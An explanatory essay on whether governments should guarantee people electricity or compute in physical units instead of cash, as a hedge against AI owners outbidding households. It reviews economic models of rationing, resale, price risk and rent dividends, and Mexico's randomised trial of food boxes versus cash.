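# Guaranteeing people energy and compute in physical units: lessons from water, spectrum, rationing and land

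## Why guarantee people energy or compute in physical units

A guarantee in physical units entitles a person to a quantity of a good, such as 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a month, instead of a sum of money. Governments have long given such guarantees, for very different reasons. Wartime states let each person buy a fixed amount of sugar, some utilities supply a first block of electricity free or at a fixed price, and in some legal systems the state holds water in trust for the public.

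AI systems may come to earn so much for their owners that the owners can outbid ordinary people for electricity, land and chips. A monthly payment that looked generous when a parliament set it could then buy very little a few years later. The case for guaranteeing people energy and compute in physical units starts from this worry. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly on specialised chips, that trains and runs AI systems.

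Some terms recur throughout the subject. The examples assume a household that pays 20 cents per kWh.

- An in-kind right is an enforceable claim to a quantity of a good. A household with a right to 300 kWh a month gets 300 kWh whatever electricity costs.
- A cash transfer is money that a person receives and then spends at whatever the price is. Here it would be $60 a month towards the same bill.
- Price risk is the risk that a good becomes dearer after someone has fixed the size of a payment. The $60 buys 300 kWh at 20 cents and only 100 kWh at 60 cents.
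- Resale means selling or leasing one's entitlement to someone else, lawfully (a white market) or unlawfully (a black market). A household that needs 200 kWh might sell the other 100 to a neighbour, or to a data centre.
- Topping up means buying more of the good privately on top of the guaranteed amount, as a household with an electric car might.
- Scarcity rent is income that goes to the owner of a resource because its supply cannot expand to meet demand. The owner of a vacant plot beside a substation can charge ten times the old rent without having improved the plot at all.

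### How richer buyers take a scarce good

Suppose a person lives on $1,000 a month and spends $100 of it on 500 kWh of electricity. A nearby firm can run AI systems profitably at any electricity price up to 70 cents per kWh. If the power stations cannot produce more, the price climbs towards 70 cents, and the person must pay up to $350 for the same electricity or use less of it. The person's income has not changed and nobody has broken a contract. The extra money goes to whoever owns the power stations.

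In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) model wages in an economy where a machine can do anything a person can. They therefore add human labour H and machine labour M together, writing output as Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital. One more unit of machine labour is paid what it adds to output, but it also lowers the wage of all existing labour, and the owners of capital gain exactly what that labour loses.

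The fall in wages need not last. Capital earns more, so people build more of it, and in the simplest version of the model the wage returns to where it began. But people can't build more land or other natural resources, so these eventually limit growth. Real wages then fall, and the owners of these fixed inputs collect all the rents. Workers can lose even if their wages still buy the same amount of machine-made goods, because they also consume land. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a city where rich rentiers take the housing near the centre and workers move further out and commute for longer.

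Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic result for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough compute. Wages converge to the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, or to less for jobs that are not worth automating. If reproducing an hour of bookkeeping takes $3 of compute, a bookkeeper earns at most $3 an hour. Labour's share of national income approaches zero because compute keeps growing and the supply of human work does not. Yet total wages end up no lower than before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a representative group of workers into a zone without AGI, where they would produce as much as they did before AGI. A competitive economy already employs people where they add the most, so they must add at least that much outside the zone.

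The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land and energy, the people in the zone have to compete for them with the AGI economy, and Restrepo concedes that the logic then breaks down. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that wages and land rents together would rise in any case, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But not everyone owns land, and a rise in the combined income of landlords and tenants doesn't help a tenant whose rent has gone up.

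Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, is the most pessimistic of these authors about wages. His paper *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) uses the production function Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, in which A is technology, L is labour (people and AI together), K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to one. If c is 0.1 and labour and capital both grow tenfold while land stays fixed, the wage falls by about 21 percent unless technology improves.

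Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1 percent annual productivity growth would, over 30,000 years, multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy limit production. In the past, starvation put a floor under wages by shrinking the labour supply. With AI workers, the floor becomes the running cost of an AI, which could be much lower than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100, but presents these odds as guesses and did not derive them from the equation.

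Another consequence of the equation bears more directly on physical guarantees than the odds do. The wage divided by the rent on a unit of land is aW/(cL), which does not depend on technology. So when the labour force of people and machines grows tenfold, an hour of work rents a tenth as much land as before, however fast technology improves. Workers could grow richer in almost everything else and still afford less land. This result depends on the equation's assumption that landowners always receive the same share of income. If producers find good substitutes for land, the effect is weaker.

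### Noah Smith on compute and energy

People often take the economics blogger Noah Smith for an optimist on this question. He published his argument in 2024 and reposted it on Noahpinion in 2026, with clarifications, as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

The argument begins with comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by doing the work they are relatively best at and trading for the rest. Suppose a given amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it for medicine gives up $1,000 of value, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human even though the AI is the more productive doctor. Smith argues that this holds even as compute gets cheaper, because a richer society finds more valuable things to do with it. The argument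 depends on compute being limited and on human brains not using any.

Energy is different because people need it too. Smith compares people with horses, whose numbers collapsed after the arrival of motor vehicles even though they were still good at pulling things. Horses needed urban land and human care, which had become more valuable for other uses. If AI becomes valuable enough, its owners could bid up energy until people cannot afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. Smith also gives milder precedents. Farm businesses take most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes run short, and historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

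In the 2026 introduction, Smith writes that the economic danger is less that AI takes all the jobs than that it takes the land and energy. Smith therefore favours some kind of law to stop AI from using too much of either, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centres that US Senator Bernie Sanders has called for. Smith is not sure such a law will be needed. Turning energy into compute is very expensive, and the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little. That suggests the real bottlenecks are in chipmaking, where people and AI do not compete for the same input. Smith also thinks most governments would step in before letting people starve.

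Smith and Barnett disagree less than their headlines suggest. Barnett objects that comparative advantage shows both sides gain from trade, but not that humans gain enough to eat. Smith accepts this wherever people and machines draw on the same resource. They differ mainly on how soon such a resource will run short. Smith's proposed limit on data centres would reserve energy for people in general without giving any particular person a claim to it, so poor households would still have to bid against rich ones for what was left.

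Which good to guarantee depends on what becomes scarce, and models differ on this. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) finds that people become redundant only if three conditions hold at once: AI works without human involvement, there is more compute than there are problems to use it on, and it costs too much to turn vague needs into new tasks that an AI can attempt. In that case, the rental price of compute falls to zero, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and the income goes to whoever owns the scarce opportunities. If new tasks are cheap to create, compute stays scarce and human time keeps its value because it saves compute.

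The case for guaranteeing people compute depends on whether compute keeps its price. In Garicano's bad case, compute is already free, so a right to it would add little. In Restrepo's model, compute keeps its price and its owners end up with nearly all income, so the same right would be worth a great deal.

### Electricity and memory chips in 2026

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The agency projected 950 TWh for 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. In November 2026, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* reported a newer projection of roughly 1,000 TWh.

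The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world electricity consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh every year to 2030. Each year's increase is about twice what data centres will add to demand over five years. Supply could grow much more in the longer run, since humanity consumes only about 0.1 percent of the energy the earth receives from the sun, as Korinek and Stiglitz note. On these numbers, AI is far from pricing the world's households out of electricity.

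Data centres account for a larger share of growth in electricity demand in some countries than they do worldwide. The IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in the US to 2030, and for more than half in Japan. Data centres are also built faster than the power stations and lines needed to serve them, which can raise local prices where supply is tight. Where there is spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales. High bills in 2026 also have causes other than AI. Disruption to gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz has driven gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest levels since the crisis of 2022–23.

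Memory chips are a much clearer case of outbidding. DRAM is the working memory in phones, computers and AI servers. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4 percent higher, according to figures from the analysts Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Some of the increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory, but most of it looks like scarcity rent, because buyers are paying several times as much for nearly the same quantity.

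Ordinary buyers have had to pay more or go without. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, tracked retail listings over a year and found that the price of a common 32-gigabyte memory kit (DDR5) rose 363 percent and that of a 2-terabyte solid-state drive rose 137 percent. They also cite a forecast from the market research firm IDC that smartphone shipments will fall 16.7 percent in 2026 while the average price of a phone rises 27.6 percent, to $581. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, links a steep rise in graphics processor prices to the same shortage. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported a forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter.

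AI companies also face shortages. The IEA describes a scramble for chips, grid connections and manufacturing capacity, and expects high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027. Few phone buyers can compete with the largest technology companies, which spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. The IEA expected that spending to rise by 75 percent in 2026.

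Memory makers can build more factories, so this rent may be temporary, unlike rent on land. But Burke and colleagues suspect that the old cycle of shortage and glut has ended, because manufacturers now commit more of their output to a few large customers under longer contracts. Such contracts can leave small buyers with nothing to bid on. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* reported a memory company chief's warning that the shortage could get so bad that "even money can't buy goods", in which case a bigger cash transfer would not help.

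### Cheaper goods and income other than wages

AI may also make other things cheaper, which frees money for whatever stays scarce. If the person with $1,000 a month sees their $900 of other spending fall to $450, they can pay $350 for electricity and still have $200 left. Korinek and Stiglitz expect something like this at first, because the early growth of AI mostly raises the price of things that few people want, such as silicon. This stops helping when the scarce input goes into everything else, as land and energy go into both food and housing.

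AI may also belong on the capital side of the equation rather than the labour side. Machines have so far mostly acted as capital, and in Barnett's own formula more capital raises wages. Whether AI does the same depends on whether it keeps needing a person to work with it. Garicano cites radiology, where AI models were beating specialists on some benchmarks by 2017, yet demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs because liability and the variety of real cases still require a person. But since AI in radiology still needs supervision, we can infer little from this example about AI that doesn't.

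The strongest reply to this worry is that people need not live on wages. Barnett says that people could live well after AGI on dividends, state benefits and charity. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that rents on fixed resources are unusually easy to tax without doing harm, since a landowner cannot respond to a tax by producing less land. As land and energy become more expensive, the rents on them rise, and governments can compensate people if they tax those rents.

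Korinek and Stiglitz leave open what form the compensation should take. In their most speculative scenario, AI systems that no human owns compete with people for land and energy until many people can no longer afford to raise families. People start out owning some of these resources, so one protection would be to forbid them to sell, creating what Korinek and Stiglitz call a human "reservation". The ban would be necessary because people may be less patient than AI systems, and because AI systems could earn more from the resources and so offer more for them. Energy is used up, so protecting people's access to it would require a permanent right to a flow. As an alternative, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest an income adjusted regularly to keep pace with the prices of these resources. In principle this would give people the same protection, but it works only if the adjustments are prompt and accurate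 and there is still energy for sale.

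## When a fixed quantity serves people better than money

Most economists start from the view that cash is better. Currie and Gahvari (2008) set out the usual argument in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*. Applied to electricity, it compares giving a household 300 kWh a month with giving it the $60 that this electricity costs. The household can still buy 300 kWh with the $60, so cash can't leave it worse off. If it would rather use 200 kWh and spend $20 on food, cash leaves it better off. A household that would use 500 kWh anyway does equally well with either, because the free electricity saves it $60.

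This assumes households may buy more electricity but may not resell any. If accepting the 300 kWh meant giving up the right to buy more, as tends to happen with public housing, the household that uses 500 kWh would want the cash too. If households could sell their unused electricity at the market price, it would be as good as cash.

Governments still give a great deal in kind. In the US in 2002, in-kind programmes, including schools, made up 93 percent of public spending on children. Currie and Gahvari think governments do this mainly because taxpayers care about what poor people consume and not only about how satisfied they are. In one of their examples, a poor person has an income of 100 and splits it equally between two goods that cost 1 each. With a cash transfer of 125, the person buys 112.5 units of each. If the government instead gives 125 units of the first good, the person consumes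 all 125 and spends the 100 on the second. Taxpayers who care mainly about the first good prefer this, because the person consumes more of it for the same tax.

The economist James Tobin wanted governments to provide both cash and certain essential goods. His best-known statement of the idea is *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970). According to Dimand (2003), Tobin, like Milton Friedman, favoured cash transfers through a negative income tax because they reduce poverty without interfering with prices. But he also wanted an equal distribution, outside the market, of "commodities essential to life and citizenship", such as education, food stamps and basic housing. People can accept large differences in income and still object to large differences in a few particular goods. Electricity for light and heating would fit easily on Tobin's list. The case for compute is less clear, and probably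 depends on how much people come to need AI for work, schooling and dealing with the state.

### Weitzman's formula for prices and rations

Even if a society wants a good to go to the people who need it most, it might do better to sell the good than to hand it out. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, compared two ways of dividing a fixed supply. A government can let the price rise until demand equals supply, or it can give everyone the same ration. Rich people get too much when the good is sold, while people with unusual needs get the wrong amount when it is rationed equally.

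Each person in the model demands x = A − Bλp + ε units.

- x is the number of units the person buys at price p. A and B are constants that set the height and slope of the demand curve.
- ε is the person's need, measured by how much more the person would buy than others with the same income. It averages zero.
- λ is the marginal utility of income, or how much an extra dollar matters to the person. It is high for the poor and low for the rich, and averages one.
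- x̄ is the supply per person, and p̄ is the price at which average demand equals it, so A − Bp̄ = x̄.
- V[ε] and V[λ] are variances: the average squared distance of ε and λ from their means.

Weitzman takes the ideal amount for each person to be x̄ + ε, which is what they would buy if everyone had the same income. An equal ration of x̄ misses this by ε, so its average squared error is V[ε]. The market gives each person x̄ + ε − Bp̄(λ − 1). It responds correctly to need but misses by Bp̄(λ − 1), and its average squared error is B²p̄²V[λ]. The difference between the two errors is

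δ = V[ε] − B²p̄²V[λ]

When δ is positive the market does better, and when it is negative equal rations do.

In this example, A = 20 and the supply is 10 units per person, so Bp̄ = 10. Half the people need 2 units more than average and half need 2 fewer, so V[ε] = 4. The poor half has λ = 1.5 and the rich half has λ = 0.5, so V[λ] = 0.25. At average need, a rich person buys 15 units and a poor person buys 5. Both amounts are 5 units from the ideal, so the market's error is 5² = 25. That makes δ = 4 − 25 = −21, so equal rations do far better. In a much more equal society with V[λ] = 0.02, a rich person buys about 11.4 units and a poor person about 8.6. The market's error falls to 2, so δ = +2 and the market does better.

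Scarcity can also make equal rations better than the market. If data centres took half the supply in the more equal society, leaving 5 units per person, Bp̄ would rise to 15 and the market's error to 4.5. That makes δ = −0.5, so equal rations would do better even though incomes had not changed. In this example, rations do better once supply falls below about 5.9 units per person. A country with fairly equal incomes could therefore have good reason to let the market allocate electricity today but switch to equal rations if AI made electricity very expensive.

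Weitzman also gives a version that a regulator could estimate from household bills, δ = 2V[ε] − σ², where σ² is the variance of purchases across the whole population and V[ε] is the variance among people with the same income. In the first example this gives 8 − 29, or −21 again.

The model assumes that need and income are unrelated, but poor people may live in draughty homes that take more energy to heat. It also considers only a single price or a single ration, and Weitzman accepts that a schedule of prices, such as a cheap first block followed by a more expensive one, could beat both. Finally, it holds supply fixed. Weitzman credits Tobin with the point that the choice between prices and quotas can depend on how strongly supply responds, since a high price encourages companies to build power stations. Where supply responds, a government that provides the good itself may also help buyers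 outside the programme. Coate, Johnson and Zeckhauser (1994) point out in *Pecuniary Redistribution through In-Kind Programs* that in-kind programmes can move rents from suppliers to consumers, provided some suppliers earn rents and supply grows as the price rises.

The biggest omission is who receives the money. Under the market system, buyers pay p̄x̄ per person, and Weitzman warned that where it goes "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". If it goes to an oil billionaire, the poor lose both the good and the money. If the state shares it out equally, the poor can buy more of the good, which weakens the case for rations.

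### Sah on rations that people can sell

Sah (1987), in *Queues, Rations, and Market*, puts this money back into the comparison. Sah asks which system leaves the poor best off when there is too little of a good to meet demand at its cost price, and ranks four systems from best to worse:

1. rations that people may resell
2. rations that they may not resell
3. queues
4. the unrestricted market

Suppose the supply is 10 units per person and the government sells rations at cost, $1 a unit. A poor person who may not resell buys 6 units for $6. If resale is legal and the market price is $3, the same person buys all 10 units for $10, sells 4 for $12, and ends up with 6 units and a $2 gain, which is $8 better than without resale. Queues rank third for the poor, behind both kinds of ration, because people spend time waiting as well as money, though someone with a low hourly wage gives up little income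 by waiting. The market ranks last because the poor pay the full $3 a unit and own none of the companies that collect the extra $2.

Governments often try to stop people from selling rations, and Sah's result suggests that this can hurt the people they are trying to help. But resale doesn't benefit everyone, though Weitzman had assumed it would. When resale is illegal, poor people leave part of their ration unclaimed, so the government can set everyone's limit above the average supply, say at 12 units. Someone who uses 11 units at $1 each then pays $11. With resale, everyone claims the full ration, so the limit falls to 10. The same person then has to buy the eleventh unit for $3, and pays $13 in total.

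So the ranking depends on the poor using less of the good than average. This is plausible for electricity in general but wrong for a poor household with electric heating and bad insulation, or one that runs medical equipment at home. Such a household could be better off if its neighbours were not allowed to sell. The rich usually do best with no intervention, because they tend to own more of the scarce good than they consume.

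### Price risk

The standard argument for cash ignores price risk. When prices vary, a fixed quantity and a fixed payment differ even if they cost the same on average. Gadenne, Norris and colleagues (2023), in *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance*, work out when the fixed quantity is better. They compare z units of a good with a fixed payment large enough to buy z units at the average price. The household's gain from receiving the good is

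z × Cov(marginal utility of income, price)

A fixed quantity of a good serves a household better than an equally costly fixed payment when an extra dollar tends to matter more to the household in periods when the good is expensive. In that case, the covariance between the good's price and the value of an extra dollar is positive.

Suppose electricity costs $1 a unit with probability 3/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. The average price is $1.75, so a right to 100 units costs the government as much on average as a cash transfer of $175. That cash buys 175 units when electricity is cheap but only 43.75 when it is expensive. The right is worth $75 less than the cash in cheap periods and $225 more in expensive ones, and these differences average to zero. But if an extra dollar is worth twice as much to the household when electricity is expensive, the right is better on average, by the equivalent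 of $56.25 valued at what a dollar is worth to the household in cheap periods.

The covariance isn't always positive. Households that don't mind risk may like variable prices, because they can buy a lot when the good is cheap. The covariance also depends on whether a household's income rises with the price. Families that sell solar power and people with shares in power companies earn more when electricity is expensive, but pensioners on fixed incomes don't. In India the covariance was positive for poorer households, and an expansion of subsidised grain made people's calorie intake less sensitive to food prices.

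The result also holds if the household can sell the units it doesn't want at the market price. The government now carries the risk, paying $100 in cheap periods and $400 in expensive ones. It can do so more easily if its own income rises with the price, for instance because it owns power stations or taxes their profits.

In Gadenne and colleagues' model, the best insurance is a cash payment that changes with the price by just enough to keep an extra dollar equally valuable to the household at all times. A right to a fixed quantity only approximates this, because its value always rises in proportion to the price. They turn to goods partly because governments in poor countries often can't measure local prices quickly or accurately enough to adjust cash payments. Electricity tariffs are easier to observe than village rice prices, so that objection to indexed cash is weaker for electricity in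 rich countries. It is stronger for compute, because providers charge for language models by the token, a small piece of text, and a token from this year's model may do far more than one from last year's. An official would have to decide whether a price index should follow tokens, chip hours or completed tasks.

### Topping up and targeting

A government that wants to help only some people, but doesn't know exactly who they are, can learn something about people's circumstances from how much of a good they choose. Kang and Watt (2026), in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*, study a government that offers subsidised quantities alongside a private market. They write θ for the strength of a person's demand, ω(θ) for the value to society of giving that person a dollar, and α for the value of a dollar in the government's budget.

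If people who accept the subsidised good can't top up, the government can improve on the market whenever

max ω(θ) > α

A single group that deserves the money more than the budget does is enough. If people can top up, the condition is stricter:

max E[ω(θ) | θ ≥ θ̂] > α

Here the maximum is over possible cut-offs θ̂, and E is the average value of a dollar among everyone whose demand is at or above the cut-off. E includes people with higher demand because they can take a subsidy meant for small users and buy the rest privately.

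Suppose there are three equally large groups of electricity users and α is 1.2. A dollar is worth 1.8 in the hands of small users, who are mostly poor, 0.9 for medium users and 0.3 for large ones. If topping up isn't allowed, the government can do some good by offering a small free quantity, since 1.8 is above 1.2. Larger users won't take it because they would have to give up the rest of their electricity. If topping up is allowed, everybody takes it. The best average the government can then reach is 1.0, across all three groups, which is below 1.2, so it should leave the market alone and spend the money elsewhere.

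If the largest users are also the neediest, as in Kang and Watt's example of disability care, topping up makes no difference. The government can then subsidise high levels of use, which few people outside the intended group will want.

It would be hard to ban topping up for electricity or compute. A household can't easily live within 300 kWh in a month when someone falls ill, and a person whose free AI account doesn't allow upgrades can open a paid account elsewhere. Kang and Watt's result is therefore a reason to be sceptical of small free blocks as a way to target the poor. A right that everyone receives equally, as protection against scarcity, doesn't depend on telling rich from poor. The result is less relevant to outbidding, because their model assumes producers can supply any quantity at a constant cost, so nobody's purchases raise the price for anyone else. The model also rules out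 cash payments within the programme itself, although the government can still value money it spends on other things.

### Song on automation and scarcity rents

In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) asks what happens to the price of fixed resources when AI makes other things cheap. The paper is purely theoretical, and its simulations use invented numbers. Song used generative AI for much of the work, including derivations, and says the proofs still need a final human check. However, the central result is short enough to verify by hand.

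People in the model buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. After paying for the automated good, they divide the rest of their spending between land and everything else in a fixed ratio, β to γ. If M is the economy's total resources apart from land, q the price of the automated good and X the quantity sold, then total land rent is

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

where p is the price of using a unit of land and S is the amount of land. Automation lowers q, but rent depends on the product qX. Let M be 1,000 and β/γ be one half. If people spend 400 on automated goods, land rent is 300. If automation makes these goods so cheap that people spend only 200 on them, rent rises to 400, because the money they save goes partly into bidding for land. If people respond to lower prices by buying so much more that they spend 500, rent falls to 250.

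Whether automation raises or lowers rents depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. Song measures this by the curvature of marginal utility, which is the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone is alike, automation raises rents if the curvature is above one and lowers them if it is below one. So cheaper AI doesn't necessarily make land more expensive. However, the model leaves out AI systems competing for land or energy on behalf of their owners, which could raise rents even when this mechanism does not.

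Song also separates two situations in which the amount of compute is fixed. In the first, compute is used together with other inputs, and demand for the output doesn't grow. As the technology improves, the same chips do more, and the rent on them falls towards zero; in Song's simulations, it fell from 64 to almost nothing. In the second situation, compute puts a hard limit on output, and people want more than the limit allows. The rent then persists, and in the simulations it rose from 446 to 607. Whether a right to compute will be worth much therefore depends less on how many chips exist than on whether people would use more if they had them. The second situation fits better for now, given how scarce memory chips were in late 2026.

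Song repeats the standard argument about cash versus goods but adds an important exception. Direct provision is the cheapest policy if the aim is literally that nobody should consume less than some floor. Suppose a household uses 200 kWh at 20 cents per kWh and spends a quarter of any extra money on electricity. The government would have to give it $80 in cash to raise its use to 300 kWh, and $60 of that would go on other things. Supplying the 300 kWh directly would cost $60. The household might well prefer the $80, so the cheaper policy makes sense only if the goal is the floor itself.

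For a resource in fixed supply, the government can also give people points that they can spend only on that resource, like wartime ration coupons. If everyone has the same number of points, everyone gets the same amount. In Song's model, this is the best possible division when people value the resource equally, and it gets worse as their needs diverge. Markets handle differences in need better but also favour people with more money. Points work better than the market when needs are similar and the people with the most purchasing power also own most of the resource. Weitzman reached a similar conclusion in a different way. The market can work better when cash-poor people own much of the resource, as elderly homeowners may.

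### An equal share of the rent

A cash payment can always buy the same quantity of a resource if it changes in proportion to the resource's price. Suppose S units sell at price p and N people share the proceeds equally. Each person receives pS/N, which buys S/N units. If the price triples, so does the payment, and it still buys S/N units. This kind of payment is a rent dividend, an equal cash share of the resource's scarcity rent.

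For electricity, the government has to subtract the cost of running the power stations from the sales revenue, since only the remainder is scarcity rent. In the earlier example, AI pushes the price up from 20 to 70 cents per kWh, so 500 kWh costs $350 instead of $100. If the stations produce 500 kWh per person at a cost of 20 cents per kWh, the rent is 50 cents per kWh, or $250 per person. Someone who buys 500 kWh and receives this rent as a dividend still pays only $100 out of pocket. Sah's resalable rations at cost price, which in effect give everyone equal ownership of the scarce good, have the same result.

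A freely resalable right to electricity and a dividend from electricity rents are therefore nearly the same policy if the state can collect all the rent. If it collects only half, the $125 dividend leaves the person paying $225 for the same 500 kWh. People who accept this equivalence can still disagree about whether to allow resale, whether to trust the index, and which policy would last longer.

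When people can resell their shares, equal ownership doesn't lead to equal use. In Song's model, two people each divide their spending equally between land and other goods, and one of them has 80 percent of the money. If the richer person also owns all the land, the poorer one uses 10 percent of it. If they own half each, the poorer one uses 35 percent and sells the rest of their half to the richer one. Both prefer this to an enforced equal division, so a ban on resale needs another reason. Society may care about the good itself, as Tobin did, or expect people to sell under pressure and regret it.

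It also matters whether people sell one month's energy or the permanent right to it. Someone who sells this month's 300 kWh still gets another 300 next month, but someone who sells the right gets nothing more. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested a ban on sales because they worried that impatient people would part with their land and energy for good. That is a reason to ban only permanent sales. A government could allow monthly sales and keep most of the benefit that Sah found for the poor. But if everyone sells to data centres in the same winter, homes will still be short of electricity that winter. A government that wants homes to stay warm would have to restrict monthly sales too, at least during shortages.

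Indexed payments can also be too low. If the price triples in February and the government doesn't adjust payments until the following January, people go short for most of a year. Payments based on a national average price won't cover the bills in a town where a new cluster of data centres has pushed up the local price. A right in kWh avoids both problems, because the supplier has to deliver the quantity whatever it costs. The right still has to be enforced, and there has to be enough electricity to supply it.

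A right to a fixed quantity might be harder to erode than a cash payment. A government that wants to save money can let a cash payment lag behind prices without ever voting to cut it, but to reduce a right from 300 kWh to 200, it has to change a number that every household can see. Theory isn't enough to show that the physical right is more durable, though, and a visible number is also an easy target for cuts in a budget crisis.

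### Universal basic capital as a rival

Some economists would rather give people a share of the capital that AI makes valuable. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys proposals for universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for example through a public fund that holds shares in large companies. In the paper's model, once AI can do all essential tasks, physical capital such as compute and robots becomes the bottleneck and its owners receive almost all income. From then on, only policies that spread the ownership of this capital or the income from it reduce inequality for long. A tax on AI services, such as a charge per token, may help at first but eventually raises very little, because the share of income going to AI software shrinks towards zero.

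A basic income paid for by a capital tax could produce the same incomes as basic capital. Growiec and colleagues prefer basic capital partly because it grows automatically with the capital stock. They predict that a basic income would give capital owners an incentive to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits, though they admit this is speculative. They also argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, since the policy would otherwise stop reducing inequality.

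Basic capital protects people better against falling wages than against expensive energy. Its payout depends on the income from capital in general, and the model of Growiec and colleagues has no land or energy in its production function. Suppose a person's capital income doubles from $1,000 to $2,000 a month while the price of electricity rises tenfold, from 20 cents to $2 per kWh. Their 500 kWh a month now costs $1,000 instead of $100, which leaves $1,000 for everything else, slightly more than the $900 they had before. A price above $2.20 would leave them worse off. If land and food also become much more expensive, they are worse off even at $2.

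A fund could reduce this risk by owning power stations, grid connections and land as well as shares in technology companies. The more it concentrated on these assets, the closer its payments would come to a rent dividend. Such a fund would also suit countries without large AI companies, because their land and power stations can't be moved abroad. Growiec and colleagues note that capital owners can move their wealth abroad to escape taxes, and that foreigners may own much of the AI used in a country behind the technological frontier.

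## What happened where cash and goods were compared

Several governments have run programmes that let economists compare giving people goods with giving them cash. Most of these programmes handed out food, and only Iran's involved energy. Mexico's provided the cleanest test because the government randomly chose which villages got food and which got cash.

### Mexico's food boxes

In late 2003 Mexico launched the Programa de Apoyo Alimentario (PAL), which eventually served about 5,000 very poor villages. The government picked 208 villages in the south for a trial. In half of them, poor households received a monthly box of rice, beans, oil, powdered milk and other packaged food. In a quarter they received 150 pesos a month (about $15), and in the rest they received nothing. About 89 percent of households qualified.

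*The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) compared shop prices in 194 of these villages after the programme had run for 8 to 22 months. The foods in the box cost 3.9 percent less in villages that got boxes than in villages that got cash. Cash barely changed prices. The boxes lowered them because trucks brought in extra food and villagers needed less from the shops.

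Most of this effect came from the poorer, smaller and more remote half of the villages, where the gap was 5.3 percent. In the other half it was 2.5 percent, which could easily be chance, though the true gap may have been the same in both halves. The contrast was sharper when villages were compared by competition between shops. The gap was 5.5 percent where shops seemed to have market power and zero elsewhere. It was also larger in villages isolated from the national market, at 6.3 percent where prices did not follow Mexico City's and 0.6 percent where they did.

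Estimates of how much the lower prices were worth to a household vary. In a 2011 working paper, Cunha and colleagues put the gain at 11 percent of the transfer. In a 2015 version, they put it at over 40 percent, but only in villages far from a large market. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, repeats the 40 percent figure without that restriction. The published 2019 article reports a gain of 28 pesos a month, or 14 percent of the transfer, in the less developed half of the villages, but only about 3 pesos across all villages.

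The estimates changed so much partly because the definition of a remote village changed, and partly because households spent far more on other food than on the foods in the box. In the 2015 version, cash raised food prices in remote villages by 5 percent. In the 2019 article, it raised food prices in less developed villages by 1.5 percent. A household that spends 1,300 pesos a month on food, roughly the average, would lose 65 pesos a month under the first estimate and 20 under the second. Even the 28 pesos is very uncertain, since an estimate that large would occur about half the time if there were no real effect. The fall in the price of the boxed foods is much better established than the total saving.

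The boxes also held more food than the cash could buy. The government paid about 150 pesos wholesale for food that cost 206 pesos in village shops, and it set the cash payment at the wholesale price. Tagliati (2018), in *Welfare Effects of an In-Kind Transfer Program*, estimates that recipients valued the box at 80 percent of its shop price, or about 165 pesos. At that value, around 65 percent of households would still have preferred the box to the cash. Cunha and colleagues estimate the value at 146 pesos, assuming that food lost two thirds of its value if recipients resold it or would not otherwise have bought it.

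Which programme was the better use of public money depends on which estimate is right. The government put delivery costs at 30 pesos per box and 20 pesos per cash payment. Each peso spent on the food programme therefore produced about 0.92 pesos of value by Tagliati's estimate and 0.81 by the other, compared with 0.88 for the cash programme.

Much of the waste probably came from powdered milk. It made up more than a third of the box's value, and the villages received over eight times as much as they would otherwise have consumed. The beans amounted to less than a third of what people would have eaten anyway. A modest block of electricity is like the beans, because most households already use more than that. For someone who rarely uses AI, a compute allowance is more like the milk, and would be worth little unless they could resell it.

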